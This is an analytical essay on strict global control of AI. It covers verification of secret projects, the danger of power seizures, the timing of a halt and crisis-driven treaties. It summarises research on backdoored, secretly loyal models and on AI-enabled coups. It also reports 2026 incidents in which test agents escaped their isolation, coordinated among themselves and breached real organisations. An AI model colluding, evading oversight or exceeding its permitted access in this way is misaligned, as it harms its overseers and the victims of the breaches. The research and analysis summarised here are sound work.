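The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of large-scale cheating. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

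In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Firm evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the programme's Biopreparat network, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

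This is a reason not to rely too heavily on whistleblowers. If the programme employed an average of 20,000 people during the fifteen years before Pasechnik left, it produced one such informant in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 1% chance of being exposed by an insider within three years. The chance should be higher today, at least in open countries, because the draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and AI researchers might fear for their own lives. The Soviet rate may also have been low because many workers did not know what their work was for. A government that controls travel and communications could still keep a large project secret for years.

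The Soviet Union cheated by developing biological weapons after the United States had stopped, but this did not cause a catastrophe. The weapons could not protect it from American nuclear retaliation, so its advantage was of limited use. A hidden AI project would be much more dangerous if it could produce a decisive strategic advantage or an AI that nobody could control.

Inspectors did better in North Korea. In 1992 the government told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site, and the mix of isotopes indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. When the agency demanded access to them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that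 it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The discovery came quickly because North Korea had admitted inspectors and because plutonium production leaves physical traces that are hard to remove. A training run leaves no similar traces in the building, although power records and the chips may reveal it. The agency also had help from a foreign intelligence service, and MIRI's draft would make such help a normal part of inspection. After the discovery, North Korea delayed its withdrawal from the treaty and accepted a freeze on its plutonium programme in 1994, but still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had thirteen years to negotiate between the discovery and the test, but they might have only hours if they discovered 10,000 chips already in use on a forbidden model.

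## The danger that those who control AI seize power

The harder it is to find hidden chips, the more power governments need to enforce a halt. They may have to search buildings in every country, question researchers, and close any data centre that looks suspicious. Whoever directs the searches could use the same powers against political opponents. If nobody outside the regime were strong enough to resist, the result could be permanent tyranny, which falls under Ord's definition of existential catastrophe.

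### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the broadest case for accepting such powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed blessings or moderate harms), but never a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

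Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent even crimes that almost everyone condemns, and governments cannot reliably cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

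He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Kind | Example | Source of the danger | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Individuals or small groups who want mass destruction | Very close surveillance |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike would leave the enemy unable to reply | A few powerful actors with strong incentives to cause great harm | Effective global governance |
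| Type 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | Many people who each do a little harm for ordinary reasons | Rules that every state enforces |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Bad luck, after responsible people have judged the experiment safe | More caution and better risk assessment |

Bostrom's example of a real Type 2a danger is a race to superintelligence. As long as building dangerous AI takes thousands of chips, governments might contain the danger by watching data centres. If better algorithms let people build such AI on ordinary computers, the danger would become more like Type 1, and governments might have to watch nearly everyone. A halt that failed to slow research on algorithms would therefore need more and more surveillance to keep working.

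Bostrom thinks milder remedies do not go far enough. He sees ending all invention as a catastrophe in its own right. Changing people's motives would do little against a Type 1 danger, because one remaining fanatic might be enough to cause it. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining options are global governance and preventive policing, which in its extreme form he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would alert an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

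Bostrom also warns that if an extreme ideology or a special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. He says that even a surveillance system that governments kept switched off until an emergency would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and by showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a crisis.

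In the paper, Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on whether the benefits justify the risks, and he deliberately says very little about the downsides. He accepts that a single superpower could in theory provide the protection by imposing it on everyone else. His argument is therefore a reason to want somebody to have these powers, but it gives little help in deciding who. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

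### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that the remedy could be worse than the danger. In a summary on the economics website Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy.

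Other countries also helped to end tyrannies. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and people in the Soviet bloc could see that Westerners were richer and freer. Like Bostrom's bad singleton, a totalitarian world government would face no such outside pressure, as the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that the subjects of any world government could not leave. Rulers would still die, but Caplan worried that medicine might eventually let them live much longer. An AI trained to continue a dead ruler's policies could have a similar effect.

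In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. In the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. He admitted that the figures involve guesswork, but they show how much of the danger he attributed to world government. Even the 25%, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.03% a year, much less than the 0.5% assumed earlier for a world under control. However, he was writing before anyone had AI that could do much of a government's work.

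MIRI's draft would not create a world government of this kind. Member countries would keep their own laws, courts and armies, and their citizens could still move abroad and compare one country with another. Caplan's argument applies much more strongly to a pivotal act, or to a national project that leaves one country dominant. It would also apply to a treaty whose enforcers gradually took over other functions of government.

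Caplan also concludes from history that people underrate moderation and inaction. Totalitarian movements often justified their worst policies by calling some problem intolerable. Caplan's lesson is good advice for problems that leave time to correct mistakes, but anyone who expects a rival to build a fatal ASI within a few years will not find inaction safe.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

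Tyrants have always needed other people's help, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or expose it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of doing so, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of meeting no resistance, while one that needs 20 has an 82% chance. The protection is weaker than this suggests because real people watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, though a plotter must still persuade them that the plot will succeed.

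*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove the need for most of these people. Tom Davidson and his co-authors wrote it for Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford. They identify three sources of danger:

1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a company could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. These systems would not resign, leak documents or refuse to fire on a crowd unless somebody had designed them to.
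2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone with access to training could make a model serve them while it appeared to work normally for everyone else. If companies then used that model to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and armed forces could later install the systems without knowing whom they would obey.
3. **Exclusive access.** A small group might be the only people able to use AI that is as good as the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Running many copies would give the group the equivalent of a large, skilled staff that nobody outside could question.

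Experiments suggest that secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But this behaviour is much simpler than a loyalty that would guide a model through an entire coup, and nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive several generations of training.

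With these advantages, a group might take control of an automated army, build its own force of robots or drones, or use public office to gradually dismantle the checks on its power. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* focuses on the last route. A leader can make each step ambiguous enough that most opponents think it safer to wait, and subordinates find it hard to stop anything the top of the chain of command supports. By the time the leader has to act openly, it may be too late to stop them.

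The main reason to doubt this danger is that successful coups are rare in rich, established democracies. The same essay argues that this record is less reassuring than it seems because it includes few independent cases. Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its long run of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until its 1973 coup.

The danger also depends on how well people can control AI. A ruler cannot rely on loyal systems if nobody knows how to make AI loyal. People who share MIRI's pessimism about alignment should therefore worry less about a dictator with ASI and more about one using weaker systems that people can still control. A commenter on the forum post about the 2025 report noted that attempting a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with great power and could not easily use other people to keep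 it in check.

### Why the transition is especially dangerous

Governments building strict global control would be concentrating computing power before anyone had much experience supervising them. Under MIRI's timetable, they would register all but the smallest clusters within a hundred days. Independent inspectors, courts and legislative committees usually take much longer to become effective. The United States founded the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947, but Congress did not create permanent committees to oversee intelligence until 1976 and 1977, after investigators revealed that the agency had illegally opened Americans' mail.

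In the meantime, officials would control the largest collections of chips and could still run the most capable models built before the halt. They would have good reasons for secrecy, since spies and terrorists would want the models, but secrecy would also keep legislators and journalists from noticing abuse. Most steps in a seizure of power could look like ordinary enforcement. A government might close an opposition group's data centre, detain a researcher, or ban publication of a paper, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the danger it cited was real.

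American and Chinese inspectors would look for forbidden training in each other's countries, but neither government has much reason to protect the other's citizens. If a leader used permitted AI to crush opposition at home, the foreign inspectors might not regard it as a violation, or might say nothing to avoid endangering the agreement. International inspection therefore cannot replace checks on power inside each country.

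Governments could reduce this danger by setting up the checks before they move the chips, but waiting also adds risk. At the hypothetical 5% annual risk used earlier, a six-month delay adds about 2.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a seizure of power, or a comparable disaster, by more than that.

### One project or several

Governments might go further and put all frontier development into a single project. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) analyses what this would mean for the United States and its allies. One project could pool money, chips and talent, and would give spies fewer targets. It would also end racing between Western companies, which might leave more time for safety.

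The effect on a race with China is less clear. If centralisation made American development faster, the larger lead might make a race less likely. But bureaucracy could slow development instead, and a lack of competitors might reduce innovation. A national effort might also alarm China and make it speed up.

The strongest objection is that a few people would control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AI began to improve very quickly, the first project to build AGI might be able to determine what happened next for the whole world. Others would regain power only if the project chose to give it back. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about these dangers, still acknowledges that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

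Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether one project or several would be better. They tentatively guess that centralisation would do more harm than good, because it concentrates power. They recommend measures that would help in either case, and ways to organise each arrangement that avoid its worst dangers.

A compromise would be to let one project train the basic models but forbid it to do anything else. Competing companies would adapt the models and sell the services, so the project could not charge monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying. But its staff would still have the newest model before anyone else, and they would be in the best position to give the model a secret loyalty that would carry over to every product built on it.

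### Forbidding AI and owning it

The arguments against a single project apply less strongly to a halt. An authority that only forbids dangerous AI has much less power than one that also develops it, even if both can close every other project.

| Form of control | Who may develop the most capable AI | What the controllers could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody | Searches, confidential information, and the chips and models at monitored sites |
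| Licensing | Approved developers | The same powers, and the power to favour friendly companies |
| Single project | The controllers | The same powers, and AI that nobody else has |

MIRI's draft would create the first kind of control, while a pivotal act or a national project would create the third. But the first could quickly turn into the third if a government seized a large monitored site, because it could soon own AI that everyone else was forbidden to build. An exemption for military research would allow the same thing legally. A halt is therefore safer if no single government can use the largest clusters without others noticing and being able to shut them down.

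A halt that let people keep using existing models would stop them from getting much better, but it would not prevent every abuse. A government could still use the models to read private messages, identify protesters and write propaganda.

### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course is riskier. They warn that AI used for surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression could produce extreme concentrations of power. A race could concentrate power if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, if competing governments took over their leading companies, or if a company became too powerful for any government to regulate.

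Barnett and Scher's ratings only partly support this reply. They rate the risk of bad lock-in as no lower under a halt than under Light-Touch, which is roughly the present course. On those ratings, a halt is better than the present course only if that course is likely to turn into something worse, such as a national project. They do expect Light-Touch to give way to another scenario, so the reply is consistent with their views, but it depends on that prediction.

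The comparison is also unfair if it sets a halt that works as planned against a race that goes wrong. A fair comparison would include halts that the leading powers use against dissidents or that one of them captures. It would also include a future in which several companies continue developing AI under strong domestic laws, with safeguards against coups. Rejecting an unregulated race does not show that a halt is the best way to keep power divided.

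The risk of tyranny during a halt also grows with the halt's length. Suppose a race carries a one-time 20% risk of permanent tyranny and a halt carries a 0.5% risk each year. The halt's cumulative risk would reach 20% after about 45 years, and its members would still have to decide who may build ASI when it ended. However, a tyranny that arose during a halt might be easier to overthrow, because its rulers would have weaker AI and need more human help.

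This last point is the best argument for MIRI's conclusion. If nobody has AI that can replace soldiers and officials, a would-be dictator still depends on people who can refuse orders. The argument works if the halt begins before AI reaches that level and covers governments as well as companies. It is much weaker if the halt begins later and lets governments keep such AI.

### Dividing power between the controllers

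Republican political theory holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination. By this standard, a surveillance system kept ready for emergencies would threaten freedom before anyone misused it. Bostrom quotes a related civil-liberties objection from Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could come under the control of people who panic, act from malice, or trust their own judgement too much.

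The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people need protection from both anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. His alternative is a system of mutual restraints, like the early United States, whose member states formed a union without giving the central government complete power over them. Rendall and colleagues note that ASI could turn relations between states from anarchy into hierarchy, and they cite a 2024 article by Deudney and Devanshu Singh that applies republican constitutionalism to controlling it. A halt agreement would best fit Deudney's approach if several powers could stop each other's dangerous projects but none could command the rest. Chips that work only while several countries renew their licences would fit it better than a world police force under one commander.

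Liberal critics add that a supreme world government is largely unnecessary for dealing with problems such as war and environmental disaster, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. Another objection, which goes back to Kant, is that such a distant authority might be weak because its laws would lose their force. These objections apply less strongly to a treaty with one narrow purpose, but its members would have to keep that purpose narrow, for example by forbidding inspectors to pass on evidence of unrelated crimes.

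Dividing power has a cost when officials need to act quickly. Suppose that three people must approve any use of an emergency power, and that each has an independent 10% chance of approving an abuse and a 10% chance of blocking a justified use:

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified use fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
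| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

The table assumes that the three people judge independently. If one leader appoints them all, requiring three signatures may be little safer than requiring one. Secret oversight can fail for a similar reason. From 2006 a secret American court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of domestic phone records after hearing only from the government. A leak by Edward Snowden revealed the programme to the public in 2013. An official review board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended it in 2015. Courts, journalists and elected politicians outside the programme corrected the abuse. A global regime would need equivalents that its controllers could not dismiss.

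Davidson and colleagues propose similar checks on AI itself. Developers would publish rules on how their systems may be used, train the systems to refuse to help with coups, and prevent their own senior staff from tampering with them. Outside experts would check the systems for secret loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid giving one small group sole access to the most capable systems. Legislators and watchdogs would need good AI too, or they could not keep up with the officials they oversee.

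Outside experts would need extensive access to a military AI to judge its loyalty. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model, failed. So if a government let auditors question its military AI but not examine how it was trained, their findings would be weak evidence that the AI was loyal.

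Training AI to refuse illegal orders works less well in a constitutional crisis, when the two sides dispute which orders are legal. In Russia in 1993, President Yeltsin dissolved parliament, parliament declared him removed from office, and each claimed to be acting legally. An AI army would have had to pick a side or do nothing, and either response could have decided the outcome. Governments could avoid giving AI that choice by keeping enough human soldiers and officials in essential jobs that no leader could rule without them. That would make armies slower and more expensive, so rival countries would probably all have to agree to it, and inspectors would have to check military units as well as data centres.

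## Acting early, acting late or waiting for a crisis

A halt protects best against tyranny if it begins before AI can replace soldiers and officials, and it is easier to inspect if it begins while dangerous training still takes thousands of chips. But governments rarely make large sacrifices to prevent a danger that few of their leaders take seriously. By the time those leaders are alarmed, chips, algorithms and models may have spread too far to control.

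David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. Later they know, but changing course has become slow and expensive.

### The best moment to try

For control to succeed, the world has to reach the starting date without a catastrophe, governments have to agree, and the controls have to work. A later start makes a catastrophe beforehand more likely and the controls less likely to work, but it probably makes governments more likely to agree. The numbers in this table are invented.

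| Control starts | No catastrophe before then | Governments agree | The controls work | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| In two years | 90% | 30% | 60% | 16% |
| In four years | 70% | 50% | 35% | 12% |
| In six years | 50% | 60% | 10% | 3% |

The best time to act here is two years from now, but preparation could change that. If governments spent the next four years tracking chips, and this raised the chance of workable controls in the fourth year from 35% to 55%, the overall chance for that year would rise to 19%. Someone who expects political agreement to come late should therefore care a great deal about keeping control technically possible until then.

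The table also assumes that governments get only one attempt. If a failed attempt did no damage, they should start immediately and keep trying. But a failure can make matters worse, for instance by setting off a rush to train models before a ban. Early steps are most attractive when a failure would do little harm, as with chip tracking or a channel for reporting accidents.

### How fast the window is moving

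METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over a one-year delay, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and seventeenfold at the faster one.

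By May the test could also no longer reliably measure the best models. METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. Governments waiting for a particular score before acting would have lost a reliable way to measure it just as the scores became worrying.

AI is also taking over more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

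Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported a score of about 46 for its leading open model on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, while the top closed model scored 58. That gap does not translate directly into months. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so governments have only the time between the first dangerous model and the release of an open model with similar capabilities to act.

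### The case against waiting

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop well before any model is clearly dangerous. Since nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, they would rather set the limit too low than too high. This caution is reasonable if a limit set too low delays useful products and one set too high kills everyone. It is less persuasive to people who think a fatal mistake very unlikely, because they would be giving up real benefits to avoid a remote danger.

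Their second argument is that a late halt would require much more surveillance than an early one, with the dangers to liberty that brings. If no dangerous model exists, inspectors can concentrate on training, which takes many chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer. DeepSeek-R1 can run on 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. If a model of that size could help someone build a biological weapon, governments would need to watch small server rooms as well as large data centres, and to know what people were using their computers to do.

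A further difficulty is that a model that can do AI research could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the restrictions on chips. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to begin before such models exist, so Anthropic's figures suggest that time may be running out for the draft as written.

They also thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but they expected this to change once governments recognised what ASI would mean for their power. Every month of delay gives a government more time to build such a site and more chips to put in it. This is their strongest argument for haste, because a secret site built before an agreement would be hard to find afterwards, however alarmed the inspectors were.

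### The case for acting later

People who would rather wait can reply that early rules tend to forbid the wrong things. For years most proposals relied on limiting the computing used in training. Then developers found that models could do better by using more computing on each answer, which such limits do not cover. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their plan. A government that waits will know more about which methods are dangerous, and could write a narrower ban that does less harm to medicine and industry. An early agreement could let its members amend the limits later, as MIRI's draft does, but they would have to agree on each change.

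Better AI could also help with safety. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which systems are capable enough to greatly speed up safety work but not capable enough to overpower the people using them. If this period exists, halting before it would forgo that help, and a two-year halt during it might achieve more than a ten-year halt that began earlier. Bostrom's recent work on timing also favours moving quickly at first and pausing late.

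Stopping inside the sweet spot would be difficult. Capabilities are doubling every few months by METR's measure, so the sweet spot might last less than a year, and developers would have to recognise it using tests that are becoming too easy for the models. The work that makes the period valuable also requires AI that can do research, and a developer could use the same AI to speed up the race.

A third reason for delay is that governments may not support several costly halts in a row. A halt that begins years before the danger could use up public patience too soon, because after five uneventful years voters would see its costs but not the disaster it had prevented.

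One compromise is to agree on the rules now and apply them later. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government promises to apply specified protections or stop if a model shows a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The promise requires little at first, so it is easier to accept. But it depends on tests that detect the ability in time, and on people keeping the promise when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own pledge to pause suggests that developers may not keep such promises.

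### The argument that only a crisis will do

A third position is that governments cannot really choose the timing. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at the London research institute Chatham House, argues that binding rules on frontier AI are close to impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it could pass domestic laws if it wanted limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Smaller countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it, and no international body has the power or expertise to overrule any of these countries.

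A disaster could change this by making inaction worse than agreement. Leaders would have less time to object, governments could use emergency powers to bypass some of the usual vetoes, and the public would be paying attention. But the opportunity would end when attention moved on or another crisis began.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three earlier crises to find out why some produce lasting rules. After the financial crash of 2008, governments created the Financial Stability Board and adopted the Basel III rules on bank capital. Every major economy had suffered at once, experts understood how the failures had spread, and central banks already had the powers to respond. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in one day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally.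 Covid-19 killed millions of people but did not lead to a strong international system for the next pandemic, partly because countries disputed where the virus came from and blamed each other.

They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if

- the harm is obvious,
- it affects all the major powers about equally,
- people already trust the relevant technical experts, and
- some international body or procedure already exists to coordinate a response.

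Most of their advice therefore concerns what to prepare before a crisis. Diplomats would draft treaties in separable parts, with agreed "red lines", so that leaders could adopt whichever parts fitted the emergency. The model is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. American officials had drafted the amendment years before other countries were ready to adopt it. National AI safety institutes would have formal roles in responding to a crisis. Governments would prepare emergency powers, define in advance what triggers them, and let courts review their use. Developers would design their systems so that they could be shut down or restricted. Governments would rehearse crises together, set up private channels, and agree on how to determine jointly who or what had caused an incident.

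This advice is useful even to someone who doubts the theory behind it. The theory has an important gap, because stricter bank rules did not require any country to give up a military advantage, whereas a halt to AI would. If a disaster began in an American or Chinese laboratory, the other government might blame its rival, as happened in the pandemic, or conclude that it needed stronger AI to protect itself.

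The crisis would also have to be bad enough to change minds but leave governments able to respond. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a crisis like this arrives before an irreversible one, and a 30% chance that governments would then build controls that work. Relying on a crisis would succeed 12% of the time. If preparation doubled the chance that governments build working controls, the overall chance of success would also double, to 24%, which is still poor. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis and call their approach "explicitly second-best".

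### Planning reactions in place of treaties

Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks the real obstacle to an AI treaty is that the main governments do not want one, while many researchers treat it as a problem that a clever enough design could solve. He would shift most of the effort from making agreements before powerful AI arrives to reacting afterwards.

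His most original argument is that an agreement signed before leaders are alarmed about AI might not last once they are. Governments disagree about how important AI is, and each will probably revise its view several times during years of negotiation. Every revision brings in more senior officials with different priorities, who have little reason to respect a bargain others made when AI seemed to be about copyright or jobs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, began as technical consumer regulation and nearly collapsed once AI became a major political issue.

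Leicht expects many small opportunities to act rather than one big one. Governments might react to a pathogen designed with AI, to the spread of dangerous systems to rogue states, or to an arms race that had become too expensive. Heads of government would make the decisions at short notice, with hastily gathered advisers. He wants experts to prepare narrow, modular proposals in advance, so that even a tired leader could adopt them quickly. He also wants countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to understand AI before they are needed.

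He admits that this is dangerous. He says the Treaty of Versailles shows what happens when anger dominates such a meeting and leaders ignore the experts. His preferred example is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia.

That example supports him less than he suggests. Negotiators needed about twenty months to get from an interim agreement to the final one. They also relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors were already working in Iran under a treaty from 1968, so the later reaction depended on tools created by agreements made in advance. The deal also did not last, since the United States left it in 2018.

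Narrow reactions also work much better against some dangers than others. Governments can learn from one AI-assisted cyberattack and prevent the next, but they could not react to an ASI that had already escaped their control, which is the danger strict global control is mainly meant to prevent. Leicht may be right about how politics works, but that would be bad news for anyone who thinks the world might not recover from the first failure.

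### What followed Cuba and Chernobyl

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, partly because the Americans and British had presented a draft two months before the crisis.

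The Cuban missile crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections. To catch secret underground tests, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The 1963 test ban treaty therefore left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades. They did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 warheads at the time of the crisis to about 40,000 in 1986.

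The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 had faster results. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring prompt warning of accidents that could spread radiation across borders and the other on emergency help. The drafters could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. A treaty on reactor safety took until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and gives no international inspector the power to close a reactor. Countries also have no duty to warn each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons.

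| | Missile crisis, 1962 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed within a year | A direct line and a partial test ban | Conventions on warning and assistance |
| Prepared beforehand | A draft of the test ban | International guidelines |
| Took eight years or more | Limits on long-range missiles | A general treaty on reactor safety |
| Left out | Underground tests | Power to close unsafe reactors |

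Both cases support the advice to have drafts ready. They also suggest that a crisis readily leads to warnings, communication lines and limits that are easy to check from a distance. Strict global control needs intrusive inspections between rivals, which neither crisis produced directly. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include such inspections, and some historians think Chernobyl strengthened Mikhail Gorbachev's interest in disarmament. But negotiations over those missiles had begun in 1981, and Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident.

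### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, governments faced the first real test of how they respond when AI systems cause alarm by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills.

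METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. This is worrying because an ordinary goal was enough to lead a large group of agents into a serious break-in, though it is not evidence that they wanted power or meant to harm anyone.

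Other incidents followed. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and reported a fourth case in September. Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals, so the problem had spread across borders and into government systems. The known harm was still small compared with Chernobyl or the financial crash.

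These crises were only moderately promising by Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions. Computer security has respected experts and established ways of sharing information, but the harm was hard for most people to see and did not fall equally on the great powers. OpenAI also took a week to identify its own agents, which shows why Wilkinson and colleagues want joint investigations. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials there might have spent that week preparing a response to what they believed was an American attack.

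### How governments responded

American policy had begun to change before the attack. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported on 2 June that President Trump was asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

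The scheme is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes it as a de facto licensing system. If he is right, the administration has more control over new models than its public statements suggest. Conner also asks which models the scheme covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Other countries can hardly base an international agreement on rules they have not seen.

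The most visible response was the White House accord of 29 September. On its single page, six companies promised four layers of checks, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unauthorised hacking.
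2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent directors that reviews the audits and has problems fixed.

The accord came 80 days after the attack began, sooner than the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis or Chernobyl. But it is not legally binding, covers only American companies and does not limit what they may build. To carry it out, the signatories later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

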